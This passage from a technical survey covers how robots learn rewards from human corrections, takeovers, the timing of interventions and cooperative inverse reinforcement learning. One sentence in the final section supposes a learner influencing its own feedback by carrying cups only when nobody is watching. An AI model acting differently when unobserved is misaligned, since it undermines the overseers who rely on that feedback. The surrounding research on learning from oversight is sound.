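The learner can also learn the missing feature. In feature expansive reward learning, a person moves the arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak, such as from directly above the laptop to well away from it. A neural network then learns a feature value that decreases along each of these traces, and the robot learns how much weight to give the feature from ordinary corrections.

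In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) trained neural networks to map states directly to rewards, without a list of features. They compared this approach with feature expansive reward learning and with a perceptron-style learner whose features were fixed. Ten simulated humans each gave one demonstration and 19 corrections in three tasks. When the robot had every relevant feature, the feature-based methods did at least as well as the networks. When it had none of them, the networks did better in all three tasks, even though feature expansive reward learning also received ten traces for each missing feature. A designer who knows which features matter should therefore supply them, but a method that relies on an incomplete list can do worse than one that uses no list.

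### Corrections that only make sense together

The update's derivation assumes that corrections are independent given the reward. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* describes two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag towards the wrong place. The person can push only one arm at a time. The first push moves one arm in the right direction but squeezes or stretches the bag, and the second moves the other arm to restore the bag's shape. A learner that interprets the first push separately will infer that the person doesn't care about the bag.

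The proposed remedy scores a whole sequence of $K$ pushes under each candidate reward:

$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \delta^{K-k} R(\xi^k) - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \|a_k\|^2$$

Here $\xi^k$ is the trajectory after push $k$ and $a_k$ is the force of that push. The factor $\delta$ gives earlier trajectories less weight, and $\eta$ sets the penalty for effort. The robot compares $D$ with $D^*$, the highest score that any sequence of $K$ pushes could reach under the same reward. The likelihood is approximately $e^{D - D^*}$. Finding $D^*$ is slow, but the robot can find it for each candidate reward before the task starts and then update its beliefs during the movement.

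Nine people corrected the two arms five times each, and the learner had to identify which of three candidate rewards each person had been assigned. It was right 82% of the time when it used the sequence of corrections and 53% when it used only the final trajectory. When it treated each push as independent, it was right 31% of the time, no better than the 33% expected from random guessing. In a simpler simulated task with one robot and 15 participants, the final trajectory was about as informative as the sequence. Treating corrections as connected therefore matters most when a person cannot fix everything at once.

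### Knowing which weights are uncertain

The update produces a single estimate, so the robot doesn't know which weights it has learned well. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, replace the fixed step size with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. With one weight that stays constant, it sets the step size $K$ and then reduces the variance $p$ of the estimate:

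$$K = \frac{pH}{H^2 p + n}, \qquad p \leftarrow \frac{pn}{H^2 p + n}$$

Here $n$ is the noise in the person's correction, and $H$ is the rate at which the feature count of the best trajectory changes with the weight. If $p = 4$ and $H = n = 1$, the first step size is 0.8 and the variance $p$ falls from 4 to 0.8, so the second step size is 0.44.

The filter needs trajectories that vary smoothly with $w$. With only three routes, the best route stays the same over ranges of $w$, so $H$ is zero almost everywhere and the learner would never change its estimate. Losey and O'Malley use continuous paths and a version of the filter that evaluates several nearby weights instead of using a slope.

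They also assume that the person aims for the best possible trajectory and misses it because of random noise. This assumption nearly treats the correction as a demonstration, so a small nudge from someone with $w = 10$ could mislead the filter.

The robot can use its uncertainty about the weights in two ways. During training, it can calculate in advance how much a correction would reduce the variance, and so choose a starting position, or a place for a virtual laptop, where a small change in the weights would alter its path a lot. After training, it can consider weights one standard deviation either side of its estimate and plan for the worst of them. If it is uncertain whether the person minds it crossing the table, it will go around.

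In simulations with 48 possible scenes, the filter learned faster than the preference perceptron, even though the simulated human moved only one point of the path, which broke the filter's assumption about noise. Choosing the scenes helped most when the robot already had a good estimate of one weight and a poor estimate of another. Both results come only from simulated humans.

### Editing the scene instead of moving the robot

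If a cup stands next to a laptop, dragging a robot's arm away from one also moves it away from the other, so the correction doesn't show which object the person wanted the arm to avoid. Ngui and colleagues let the person keep the robot's motion as it is and move the objects until the motion seems acceptable. The edit can then be attributed to the objects that the person moved.

In the cup example, suppose the person slides the laptop out from under route S. The route still has four steps, but its score rises from $-4 - 2w$ to $-4$. This gain of $2w$ is positive whenever $w$ is positive, whatever the step penalty is. By contrast, moving the robot from S to E shows only that a laptop step is worse than an ordinary one. Moving the laptop shows that it matters, but not how much. Ngui and colleagues suggest that people could show how much by stopping the edit exactly where the motion becomes acceptable,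 but they leave this for future work.

Their learner receives the position of the robot's hand relative to each object, along with the object's type and properties, such as whether a cup is open. In the scene with a cup beside the laptop, none of the models they tested learned from robot movements that only the laptop mattered. With scene edits, their learner found a feature close to the true one. Two variants based on graph neural networks, which infer the relations between objects, marked too wide an area as forbidden. They did better when the task was to avoid the laptop only if the robot was carrying an open cup.

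People can also use edits to express preferences that the robot's movements can't convey, such as keeping a cup on the table away from the laptop. But the researchers made all the edits themselves, in extended reality, so it is unclear whether other people would find this a natural way to correct a robot.

### Combining demonstrations, corrections and preferences

Because Jeon and colleagues give every kind of feedback the same form, a learner can combine different pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, if they are independent given the reward. Suppose a person demonstrates E and, on another occasion, improves S to E, with $\beta = 1$ both times. The demonstration is most probable when $w = 2$, while the improvement becomes more probable as $w$ increases. The product of the two probabilities is greatest when $w$ is about 2.45.

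Mehta and Losey combine demonstrations, corrections and rankings by training reward networks on comparisons. For each demonstration, they generate slightly altered versions and train each network to score the original higher. They do the same with corrections, and also train each network to score the corrected segment above the robot's original one. When a person ranks two of the robot's trajectories, the networks learn that ranking directly. They use an ensemble of three networks so that the robot can ask the person about pairs of trajectories on which the networks disagree.

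They first tested the method on 15 simulated humans, who taught a robot to carry coffee low over a table and to avoid a laptop. The robot received six pieces of feedback in every condition. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences led to lower regret than six pieces of any one kind, or three pieces each of any two kinds. The mixture also performed about as well as a method that was given all the relevant features.

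Corrections contributed much of the benefit. Corrections alone, or combined with demonstrations, beat demonstrations alone, preferences alone, and the other pairs of feedback types. Mehta and Losey explain that the human gives all the demonstrations before the robot updates its reward, whereas each correction responds to what the robot has just learned.

In the user study, 15 people each taught one of three tasks, five per task, using the combined method and three others. In all three tasks, the combined method had lower regret than adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and a method designed for Atari games. It significantly beat behavioural cloning only in the task where the robot had to keep its distance from the person.

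Participants said the combined method learned the task best, but they didn't find it easier to teach or significantly prefer it to cloning. Teaching took about ten minutes with either of these methods and more than 15 with the other two, which may have influenced the ratings. Only the combined method received all three kinds of feedback, so the study cannot separate the benefit of the mixture from that of the learning method.

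The best mix of feedback types probably changes as the robot learns. When Jeon and colleagues let a learner choose the most informative type, it selected demonstrations early on and comparisons later, once it only had to refine its estimate. They add that when people choose the type themselves, their choice is also evidence about the reward. If someone switches a robot off when they could have nudged it, the robot can infer that switching it off seemed better to them.

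## Learning from takeovers, their timing and the absence of correction

A robot that carries cups on its own will sooner or later reach a position that no demonstration covered. A human supervisor can then take over, steer it out of trouble and hand control back. The takeover includes a short demonstration, but the moment it begins is also evidence about the reward, as is every moment when the human could have taken over and didn't.

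### Why a copying learner drifts

A learner trained by behavioural cloning has seen only the states the expert visited. Experts rarely get into trouble, so their demonstrations contain few examples of recovery. Suppose a robot learns route L from people who always keep the cup 20 cm away from the laptop. If its arm drifts to within 10 cm of the laptop, it has no examples to copy and must guess what to do next. A bad guess takes it further from the demonstrations, where its guesses get worse.

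To see how much this can cost, consider a task with $T$ steps, a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and an expert who always takes the same action in a given state. Suppose that at every step the learner disagrees with the expert with probability $\epsilon$, averaged over the states the expert visits at that step. Until its first error, the learner behaves exactly as the expert would, so the chance that the first error comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon$. In the worst case, the learner never recovers and loses a reward of 1 at step $t$ and at every later step. Its expected loss is then at most

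$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, this is 5.05 for a task of 100 steps and 20.1 for 200 steps. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the loss, because the learner has twice as many chances to err and each error spoils twice as many steps on average. A learner that usually recovers loses much less, but its accuracy on the expert's states doesn't show whether it can recover.

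### Asking about the learner's own states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell addressed this problem in *A reduction of imitation learning and structured prediction to no-regret online learning* (2011). Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects expert actions in the states that the learner itself reaches:

1. Train a first policy on demonstrations.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
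3. Ask the expert what they would do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat from step 2, and finally keep the policy that does best.

Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert acts from then on. Now imagine the learner controlling the first $t$ steps and the expert controlling the rest. Giving the learner one more step changes one action, in a state that the learner's own behaviour led to. If the learner errs in such states with probability $\epsilon$, the change costs at most $\epsilon u$ on average. After $T$ such changes the learner controls the whole task, so its total loss is at most

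$$\epsilon\, u\, T$$

If each error adds at most 3 to the total loss, an error rate of 0.001 now leads to a loss of at most 0.3 over 100 steps and 0.6 over 200.

This growth is linear only if $u$ stays small as tasks get longer. If the robot can drop the cup and ruin everything that follows, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again. The learner must also be able to reach a low error rate on its own states. DAgger's theorem guarantees that, after enough rounds, at least one of its policies errs on its own states about as rarely as the best available policy does on all the states collected. This guarantee is weak if no available policy fits the expert's answers well.

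The result also compares the learner with the expert, who may not be very good. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) extends the analysis to imperfect experts and finds that the bound grows by the full amount of the expert's own shortfall.

### Why practice in the environment helps

Inverse methods that try out policies during training, such as those of Abbeel and Ng or Ho and Ermon, are less prone to drift because they also evaluate the learner on the states it reaches itself. If the robot drifts towards the laptop, its occupancy no longer matches the expert's, and the next round of training penalises the difference.

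Let $\delta$ be half the sum of the absolute differences between the learner's visits and the expert's, each scaled to add up to 1. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the learner's and expert's total rewards over $T$ steps differ by at most $\delta T$. This bound is linear in $T$ because $\delta$ already includes the consequences of every earlier error. Making $\delta$ small is the hard part, and it takes practice in the real environment or a simulator.

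*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) compared the two approaches in a driving simulator, using 20,000 steps of human driving. Behavioural cloning covered 16% of the test routes on average and never reached a destination. Ho and Ermon's method covered 44% and reached the destination in 14% of tests, but only after a million steps of practice. Practice therefore helped, but the method still did much worse than the human, who succeeded 95% of the time.

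Training a language model involves a similar choice between fixed demonstrations and the model's own behaviour. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each token is an action and the text so far is the state. Fine-tuning on fixed demonstrations teaches it to continue text written by people or by a stronger model, but in use it must continue its own text, errors included. On-policy distillation resembles DAgger in that the model writes an answer and a larger model supplies its own probabilities for the next token at every position. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports a test of this method on an 8-billion-parameter model. After training on fixed outputs from larger models, the model solved 55.0% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Distillation on its own outputs raised this to 74.4% and took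 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning from the same starting point reached 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours. The 19-point gain from distillation includes the effect of extra training, so it overstates the benefit of switching to the model's own outputs.

### A takeover from start to finish

DAgger requires the expert to name an action for every state while someone else is driving, which Luo and colleagues describe as often unnatural in time-sensitive tasks. A variant called HG-DAgger (Kelly and colleagues, 2019) lets the human take the controls instead. Most later methods use the same loop:

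1. The learner acts while the human watches.
2. The human decides whether to intervene. They usually have to decide before seeing the learner's next action, so the decision depends on what they expect it to do.
3. If they intervene, they control the robot for as long as they think necessary.
4. They return control, and the learner continues from wherever they left the robot.
5. For each step, the learner stores the state, its own action, the human's action if there was one, and the next state. It then labels the data.
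6. The learner trains on the labelled data and tries again.

The methods differ mainly in how they label the data. HG-DAgger copies the human's actions. Luo and colleagues' method, RLIF, treats the takeover as a penalty. Expert Intervention Learning, by Spencer and colleagues (2022), turns it into constraints on the values of actions. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision to intervene. Suppose a trip has eight steps and the human controls steps 5 and 6:

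| Method | Steps 1–3 | Step 4 | Steps 5–6 | Steps 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Not used | Not used | Copy the human | Not used |
| RLIF | Reward 0 | Reward −1 | Reward 0 | Reward 0 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | Good enough | Not good enough | Human's action is best | Good enough |
| MILE | Human chose not to intervene | Human chose not to intervene | Human chose to intervene, and how | Human chose not to intervene |

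Copying the expert's corrections is the simplest approach, but it teaches the learner only what to do once it is in trouble. If a safety driver always brakes just before a collision, the learner will also brake late, without learning to avoid the situation.

Under RLIF, the learner uses reinforcement learning to collect as few penalties as possible. Because it takes later penalties into account, it can learn to avoid actions that lead to a takeover several steps later. The human has to recognise trouble but need not handle it well. Accordingly, Luo and colleagues guarantee that, apart from an error term, the learner's shortfall is no larger than that of the human's own actions or that of the standard the human uses to judge the learner, whichever is smaller.

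In one simulated task, a robot hand had to rotate a pen, and the supervisor's own policy reached only about 10% of a strong reference score. RLIF reached 64%, against 29% for HG-DAgger. When the takeovers came at random moments, RLIF reached only 28%, so most of its advantage came from their timing. With a human operator and a real robot arm, RLIF learned in 20 minutes to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, and it succeeded in every test.

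However, the reward that RLIF maximises is not the human's reward. A person with $w = 2$ prefers E to L by 1, but if they find both routes acceptable and never intervene, RLIF gives both a score of 0. RLIF finds behaviour that people tolerate, which may be enough for inserting a peg.

Expert Intervention Learning stays closer to the human's values. It assumes that people have a threshold $B$ for what is good enough, and looks for action values $Q$ that satisfy

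$$Q(s,a) \ge B \ \text{(left alone)}, \qquad Q(s,a) < B \ \text{(just before a takeover)}, \qquad Q(s,a_h) \ge Q(s,a) \ \text{(during it)}$$

where $a_h$ is the human's action and the last condition applies to every alternative $a$. The first condition makes use of the steps at which the human did nothing, which HG-DAgger discards. But it treats everything the human left alone as equally acceptable, however much effort it would have taken to intervene.

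### What silence means

Suppose the learner takes E, and the human watches but does nothing. If correcting takes the human no effort, no other route can be better for them, so we can infer that $w$ is between 1 and 3, just as we could if an optimal expert had demonstrated E.

Now suppose that correcting the robot reduces the human's reward by 1. The human will correct it only if the move gains more than 1. Moving the robot from E to S gains $1 - w$, so silence implies only that $1 - w \le 1$, or $w \ge 0$. Moving it to L gains $w - 3$, so $w$ is at most 4. In general, if correcting reduces the reward by $c$, silence implies that $w$ is between $1 - c$ and $3 + c$. But a correction is stronger evidence when $c$ is larger. A person who moves the robot from E to L has $w$ above 3 if $c = 0$, but above 4 if $c = 1$.

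The range also depends on what the learner did. If it takes S and correcting costs 1, silence means $w$ is at most 2 but gives no lower limit. A learner that treats every silent trip as a demonstration of the best route would wrongly conclude that $w$ is below 1.

Korkmaz and Bıyık turn this reasoning into probabilities. They assume that the human has an action in mind, which they choose in proportion to its exponentiated value, and that they compare it with what they expect the learner to do. The chance of a takeover in state $s$ is

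$$P(\text{takeover} \mid s) = \sum_a \pi_h(a \mid s)\, \Phi\Big(Q(s,a) - \sum_{a'} \hat\pi(a' \mid s)\, Q(s,a') - c\Big)$$

Here $\pi_h$ is the human's policy, $\hat\pi$ is the human's idea of the learner's policy, and $c$ is the cost of intervening. $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $z$, so it is 0.5 when the gain exactly equals the cost and 0.98 when the gain exceeds it by 2. If we treat each route as one action, set $c$ to 1, and suppose the human expects E, the chance of silence is as follows:

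| $w$ | Chance that the human stays silent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.06 |
| 10 | under 0.001 |

The sharp limits at 0 and 4 are now gradual. One silent trip multiplies the odds of $w = 2$ over $w = 4$ by only 1.5, but ten independent silent trips multiply them by about 60.

The learner knows neither $\pi_h$ nor $\hat\pi$, so Korkmaz and Bıyık train a neural network for each. One network has to predict both when people intervene and what they do, and it becomes the learner's new policy. Korkmaz and Bıyık don't need to estimate $Q$ separately, because under their assumption the human's action probabilities determine the differences between action values. As with demonstrations, the reward is determined only up to potential shaping.

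On a real robot arm that had to fit an octagonal block through a hole, the method reached 80% success after four rounds of three supervised trials each. Methods that copied corrections, with or without extra weight on them, barely improved. In a study with ten people, the model of takeovers predicted them better than a plain neural network, and better than always guessing that the person would do nothing. These are fairly weak baselines, and beating them doesn't show that people actually make the cost-benefit comparison the model assumes.

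### Silence from people who aren't watching

The absence of a correction gives no information about the preferred route if the human isn't watching. For example, if correcting takes no effort but the human watches only 70% of trips, someone with $w = 10$ will leave the robot on E 30% of the time, despite strongly preferring L. The probability that this person makes no correction on five trips in a row is only 0.24%, so after five such trips, a learner that allows for inattention can still rule out $w = 10$ with some confidence.

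That calculation assumes the person's attention on one trip is unrelated to their attention on the next. If they left the room before the first trip, all five trips are silent for the same reason, and together they are no more informative than one. The learner should therefore treat a long silence as approval only if it has evidence that the person was there, such as a recent correction or a camera that shows them watching.

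Inattention can also produce false corrections, such as when someone touches a pedal by accident. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) found that drivers were irritated when their car learned from unintended interventions, and that they struggled to overwrite what it had learned. The paper recommends learning only from interventions that a driver repeats at the same place.

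### Late reactions

People also need time to react. Suppose the laptop step on route E is the third of five and the human takes two steps to respond. They take over at step 5, and RLIF penalises step 4, which doesn't touch the laptop. Expert Intervention Learning has a similar problem if its window before the takeover is too short, because it then counts the laptop step as good enough. The absence of a correction during the last two steps of a trip doesn't show whether the human approved of them, since the trip ends before the human can react.

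*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) measured how much late takeovers harmed learning on a simulated humanoid. HG-DAgger was trained on equally large datasets from a computer supervisor that intervened with different delays. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones. In this task, any benefit from seeing how to recover from serious errors didn't make up for the missing examples of how to avoid them.

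One remedy is to treat the takeover as starting earlier than it did. Schwager and colleagues do this in a driver-assistance system that controls a car's speed, extending each pedal intervention backwards by half its length, up to 3 seconds. If a driver presses the accelerator from 100 m to 160 m, the system treats the intervention as starting at 70 m. It then averages the driver's speed with its own, because people tend to overreact when correcting.

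In the study, 43 people drove a 4.5 km route several times in a simulator. They overrode the car's speed for 55% of the driving time with the standard system and 23% with the learning system, and 40 of the 43 rated the learning system's choice of speed higher. But everyone drove with the standard system first, so practice may explain some of the change. The study also didn't test the learning system without the backward shift, and the largest improvement was in changes to the set speed, which the system mostly copied without shifting. The results therefore support learning from takeovers in general more than they support this treatment of delay.

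Zhu and colleagues ask the human how late they were. After each takeover, the human rates the situation from 1, for a minor error, to 4, for a crash that has happened or that they could no longer prevent. The rating $\alpha$ serves as an estimate of how much accumulated error they tolerated. If segment $i$ led to a takeover and segment $j$ did not, and $\alpha_i \ge \alpha_j$, then

$$\text{cost}(i) > \alpha_i \ge \alpha_j \ge \text{cost}(j)$$

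The learner fits a cost function to many such comparisons. A step that appears in bad segments but not in good ones will gradually get a higher cost, so the learner doesn't have to identify which step made a particular segment bad.

In a highway simulation with human supervisors, this learner travelled 928 units on average and crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 510 units and 85% for HG-DAgger. Expert Intervention Learning did worst, at 130 units and a failure in every run, because when takeovers came late it classed many dangerous states as acceptable. The new method also did better than HG-DAgger on a roundabout, but completed an intersection about as often. Using rougher ratings on the highway reduced its distance to 706 units, still further than the alternatives. However, it learned from more than 2,200 takeovers in that task, and few people would want to supply so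 many.

### Showing people where the learner is heading

If the learner shows its plans, people can intervene before anything goes wrong. In Cai and colleagues' method, a driving simulator predicts the car's path over the next ten steps (one second) if the car repeats its current action. The simulator draws this path on the screen, and the human takes over if the path leads to a crash.

An early takeover creates a new difficulty, because the learner never enters the dangerous states and so gets no corrections there. Cai and colleagues fill the gap with predicted states. If the human chooses $a_h$ over the learner's action $a_n$ in the current state, the learner assumes that they would make the same choice in each of the next $L$ predicted states. It adds all of these preferences to its training data and minimises

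$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(a_h \mid \tilde s) - \beta \log \pi(a_n \mid \tilde s)\big)$$

for each predicted state $\tilde s$, in addition to copying the human's actions in the states where they took over. Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the learner responds to each preference.

The assumption becomes less plausible further into the future, since steering left may be correct now but wrong half a second later. A larger $L$ covers more of the states the learner is likely to visit, but also makes more of the assumed preferences false. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on the learner's shortfall that reflects both effects. In the driving task, $L = 4$ worked best.

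With a real human supervisor and 10,000 steps of training, the learner reached its destination in 76% of tests, compared with 46% for the best of the other takeover methods. The human controlled the car for 2,900 steps, compared with 4,900 under that other method. Separate tests with a computer supervisor show that both parts of the training are necessary. The learner succeeded in 81% of tests with both parts, 42% when it only copied corrections and 4% when it only used the preferences.

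A takeover of this kind is evidence about the predicted future the human saw on a screen. If the prediction is wrong, the human may reject a good action, and the learner will draw the wrong conclusion about the reward. The method still worked with moderate random noise in the predictions, but Cai and colleagues tested it only in simulation.

### People wait for progress to stall

RLIF's simulated supervisors and MILE's model both assume that people compare the learner's current action with a better one. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with eight people, who each supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks. *Q-OIL* measured the quality of each action using the values of a separate, highly competent policy trained for each task.

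The robot's actions just before takeovers were about as good as its actions at other times. The difference was in the preceding steps: people took over after the robot had stopped making progress or had started to lose ground. This held for all eight participants. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore propose that people are likely to intervene when

$$V(s_t) - V(s_{t-k}) < \delta$$

where $V$ is the value of a state, $k$ is the number of steps people look back, and $\delta$ is the least progress they accept.

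On held-out data, the progress rule caught 61% of takeover steps, while a rule based on the quality of the current action caught 45%. Neither rule is a good predictor, since more than 80% of the takeovers each one predicted did not happen. But the progress rule reproduced the ranking of six learning methods under real human supervision, and the other rule did not.

Someone who doesn't correct a poor action may only be giving the robot a chance to recover, so silence doesn't always mean approval. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model doesn't capture this kind of waiting. The learner should draw conclusions from a whole stretch of silence instead of treating each uncorrected step as approved.

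The participants' corrections were also worse than most methods assume. Judged by their actions during takeovers, participants would have needed 3.2 times the necessary number of steps to finish the task, compared with 1.9 times for demonstrations. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, so a learner that treats every correction as an improvement will often be wrong. The corrections may be worse partly because people take over in awkward positions they did not choose.

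Teegavarapu and colleagues' own method gives the learner a small bonus for the human's actions, which encourages it to try similar ones without having to copy them. The bonus must not spread to earlier steps, or the learner would come to value the situations that made the human intervene. In tests with four people and two simulated tasks, the method did better than the five alternatives, and RLIF failed to learn in the time available. However, the learner also receives a reward for completing the task, so the method uses takeovers to speed up learning, not to find out what the human wants.

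### Inferring the goal from the moment of a correction

The timing of a correction can also reveal its purpose. If a robot is heading for the wrong hole in a board, the moment someone grabs it depends on which hole they had in mind. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) tested this on 3,585 corrections from 120 people, who watched a robot arm place blocks in coloured holes and could push it at any time.

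They first trained a model to predict when people would intervene, given the robot's path and a possible goal $g$. A second model related each goal to where the person grasped the arm and the direction in which they began to move it. Combining the two gives

$$P(g \mid \text{time}, \text{push}) \propto P(\text{time} \mid g)^{0.8}\; P(\text{push} \mid g)^{0.2}$$

For corrections during the first 90% of the robot's path, combining the timing and the push located the goal more accurately than using either alone. When Wang and colleagues included corrections from the final 10%, the combination did worse than the push alone. By then the person was grasping the arm close to the goal, so the arm's position was already informative. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go, since they usually let go at the goal.

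Timing is therefore most useful in the first moments of a correction, when the robot could start helping before the person has finished pushing. People in this experiment limited that opportunity by tending to wait, and only 6.5% of corrections came in the first 70% of the path.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that people's decisions depend on the history of the movement. Their main evidence is that a model using seven features of the path predicted takeovers better than one using only a measure of its efficiency. This comparison shows that people respond to more than efficiency, but not that they respond to the past, because both models received the whole path. Teegavarapu and colleagues provide more direct evidence that people respond to the past.

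### Takeovers or more demonstrations

A person can spend extra time recording more full demonstrations, or supervising the robot and taking over when necessary. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) compared these options on seven tasks for a two-armed robot, such as folding a towel or packing a box. Each policy started with 30 demonstrations. One version then received ten more. Two others went through two rounds of takeovers, with corrections from five successful trials in each round. In one, a human decided when to take over. In the other, an automatic monitor prompted a takeover when the camera images or planned movements differed too much from those in earlier successful runs.

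| Training | Average success | Extra time in control per task |
|---|---|---|
| 30 demonstrations | 31% | – |
| Ten more demonstrations | 56% | 466 s |
| Takeovers, human decides | 69% | 180 s |
| Takeovers, monitor decides | 80% | 123 s |

Takeovers concentrate the human's effort on states where the learner fails, the same advantage DAgger has over copying. They beat extra demonstrations on all seven tasks when the monitor decided the timing, but on only four when humans did. With 25 tests per task, some differences amount to one or two trials.

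The times count only the seconds when someone was controlling the robot. A supervisor also has to watch the robot while it works and wait through failed trials. If watching is as tiring as demonstrating, the real saving is much smaller than the saving in the table. The saving is larger if one person can supervise several robots and respond only to alerts from a monitor.

But a monitor also removes some of the evidence about the reward. When people choose when to take over, both the takeover and the lack of correction before it depend on what they want, but the timing of a takeover requested by a monitor shows only that the situation was unfamiliar. Someone with $w = 10$ could watch the robot take E on every trip without the monitor ever requesting a takeover, because E was common in the demonstrations. To learn about $w$, the robot would still have to let that person intervene whenever they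 chose.

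## Humans who teach and learners that affect the feedback

People who know that a robot is learning from them may behave differently than if they only wanted the task done. Someone who doesn't mind which of two routes the cup takes might pick one of them to teach the robot something about the laptop. A learner that acts can also influence the feedback it gets, for example by carrying cups only when nobody is watching. The methods described so far mostly leave out these possibilities, because they don't model what the human and the learner expect of each other.

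### A game with a shared reward

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats the human and the learner as two players on the same side. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the game by extending a Markov decision process with the following parts:

- a separate set of actions for each player, so that the next state depends on what both of them do
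- a reward $R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$, where $\theta$ describes what the human wants
- a probability distribution over the starting state and $\theta$, which both players know

At the start, only the human sees $\theta$. From then on, both see every state and action. The learner's payoff is the human's reward, so both gain when the human teaches and the learner learns, without a designer adding either as a separate goal. The learner doesn't adopt the human's desires as its own, so if it infers that someone wants coffee, it tries to get coffee for that person, not for itself.

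Losey and colleagues' method for learning from physical corrections solves a simplified version of this game.

### One planner instead of two players

In a general game of this type, each player has private observations and must reason about everything the other may have seen. Algorithms for solving such games can take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the cooperative game is easier because $\theta$ is the only thing the players don't both know.

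The game can be recast as a problem with one decision-maker, a coordinator who sees what both players see, but not $\theta$. At each step, the coordinator gives the learner an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible $\theta$. The human applies the rule to the true $\theta$, and the coordinator uses the resulting action to update the probability of each $\theta$. This problem is a partially observable Markov decision process whose hidden state is the pair $(s, \theta)$. The best policies therefore need only the current state and the learner's current belief about $\theta$, not the whole history.

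The reduced problem can still be very large. With 3 human actions and 10 possible values of $\theta$, the coordinator has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ rules to choose from at every step. The solution also assumes that the players can agree on a strategy before the human learns $\theta$, which people and robots rarely do.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study how the human and the assistant could learn a good joint strategy by playing repeatedly. In each of $T$ rounds, the human sees a preference and acts, the assistant responds, and both see the reward. The human follows an algorithm that rarely changes strategy, while the assistant follows one that adapts quickly. Their average reward then approaches at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The total shortfall below that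 level grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, or as $\sqrt T$ if the players share a code in advance. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most researchers believe is false. The result shows that coordination is possible when the human also follows an algorithm, but not that untrained people would achieve it.

### Traditional inference as a reply to an expert

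If the human demonstrates first, behaving as if no learner existed, and the learner then works alone, the learner's best response is traditional inverse reinforcement learning. The learner works out the probability of each $\theta$ from the demonstration, then chooses the policy that is best under the probability-weighted average of the rewards. The average is enough because the learner will get no further evidence.

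However, the human's best response to this learner sometimes differs from the expert behaviour that the learner assumes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this with an example in which a human and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1 - \theta$, and all values of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

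An expert makes two of whichever item they prefer. If they make two staples, the robot infers that $\theta$ is between 0 and ½, with an average of ¼. A staple is then worth ¾ on average, so the robot makes 90 staples, worth 67.5 on average, rather than 50 of each item, which is always worth 50. The same reasoning applies to paperclips. In either case, the human earns 1.5 on average and the robot 67.5, for a total of 69.

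This works badly for someone who is nearly indifferent. If $\theta = 0.49$, two staples earn 1.02 and the robot's 90 staples earn 45.9, or 46.92 together. If the same person makes one of each, they earn only 1 themselves. But the robot expects that choice only from someone with $\theta = ½$, so it makes 50 of each, and the total rises to 51. Making one of each is better whenever

$$51 > 92 \max(\theta, 1 - \theta), \qquad \text{or} \qquad \tfrac{41}{92} < \theta < \tfrac{51}{92}$$

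The gain is 5 at $\theta = ½$ and falls steadily to zero at both ends of this range, so it averages 2.5. Since the range is 10/92 wide, teaching raises the expected total by $2.5 \times 10/92 \approx 0.27$, to about 69.27. A robot that knows the human is teaching would respond in the same way, so neither player has a reason to change.

In the reviews of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that NIPS published (2016), one reviewer asked whether the result depends on the human and the robot having different options. In this example it does, because if the robot could make only 45 of each item, the mixture would never beat 90 of the preferred item, and the robot could already learn all it needs from an expert's choice. Teaching is useful when the robot will face choices that don't come up in the human's own task.

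### Showing more than the best path

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching on a grid, where the reward is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each centred on a particular place. A simulated human steers the robot for the first half of the time. The robot then infers the reward with the maximum-entropy method and acts alone from a random cell.

The expert goes straight to the highest reward and stays there. The teacher chooses the trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

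$$\theta \cdot \phi(\tau) - \eta\, \|\phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\|^2$$

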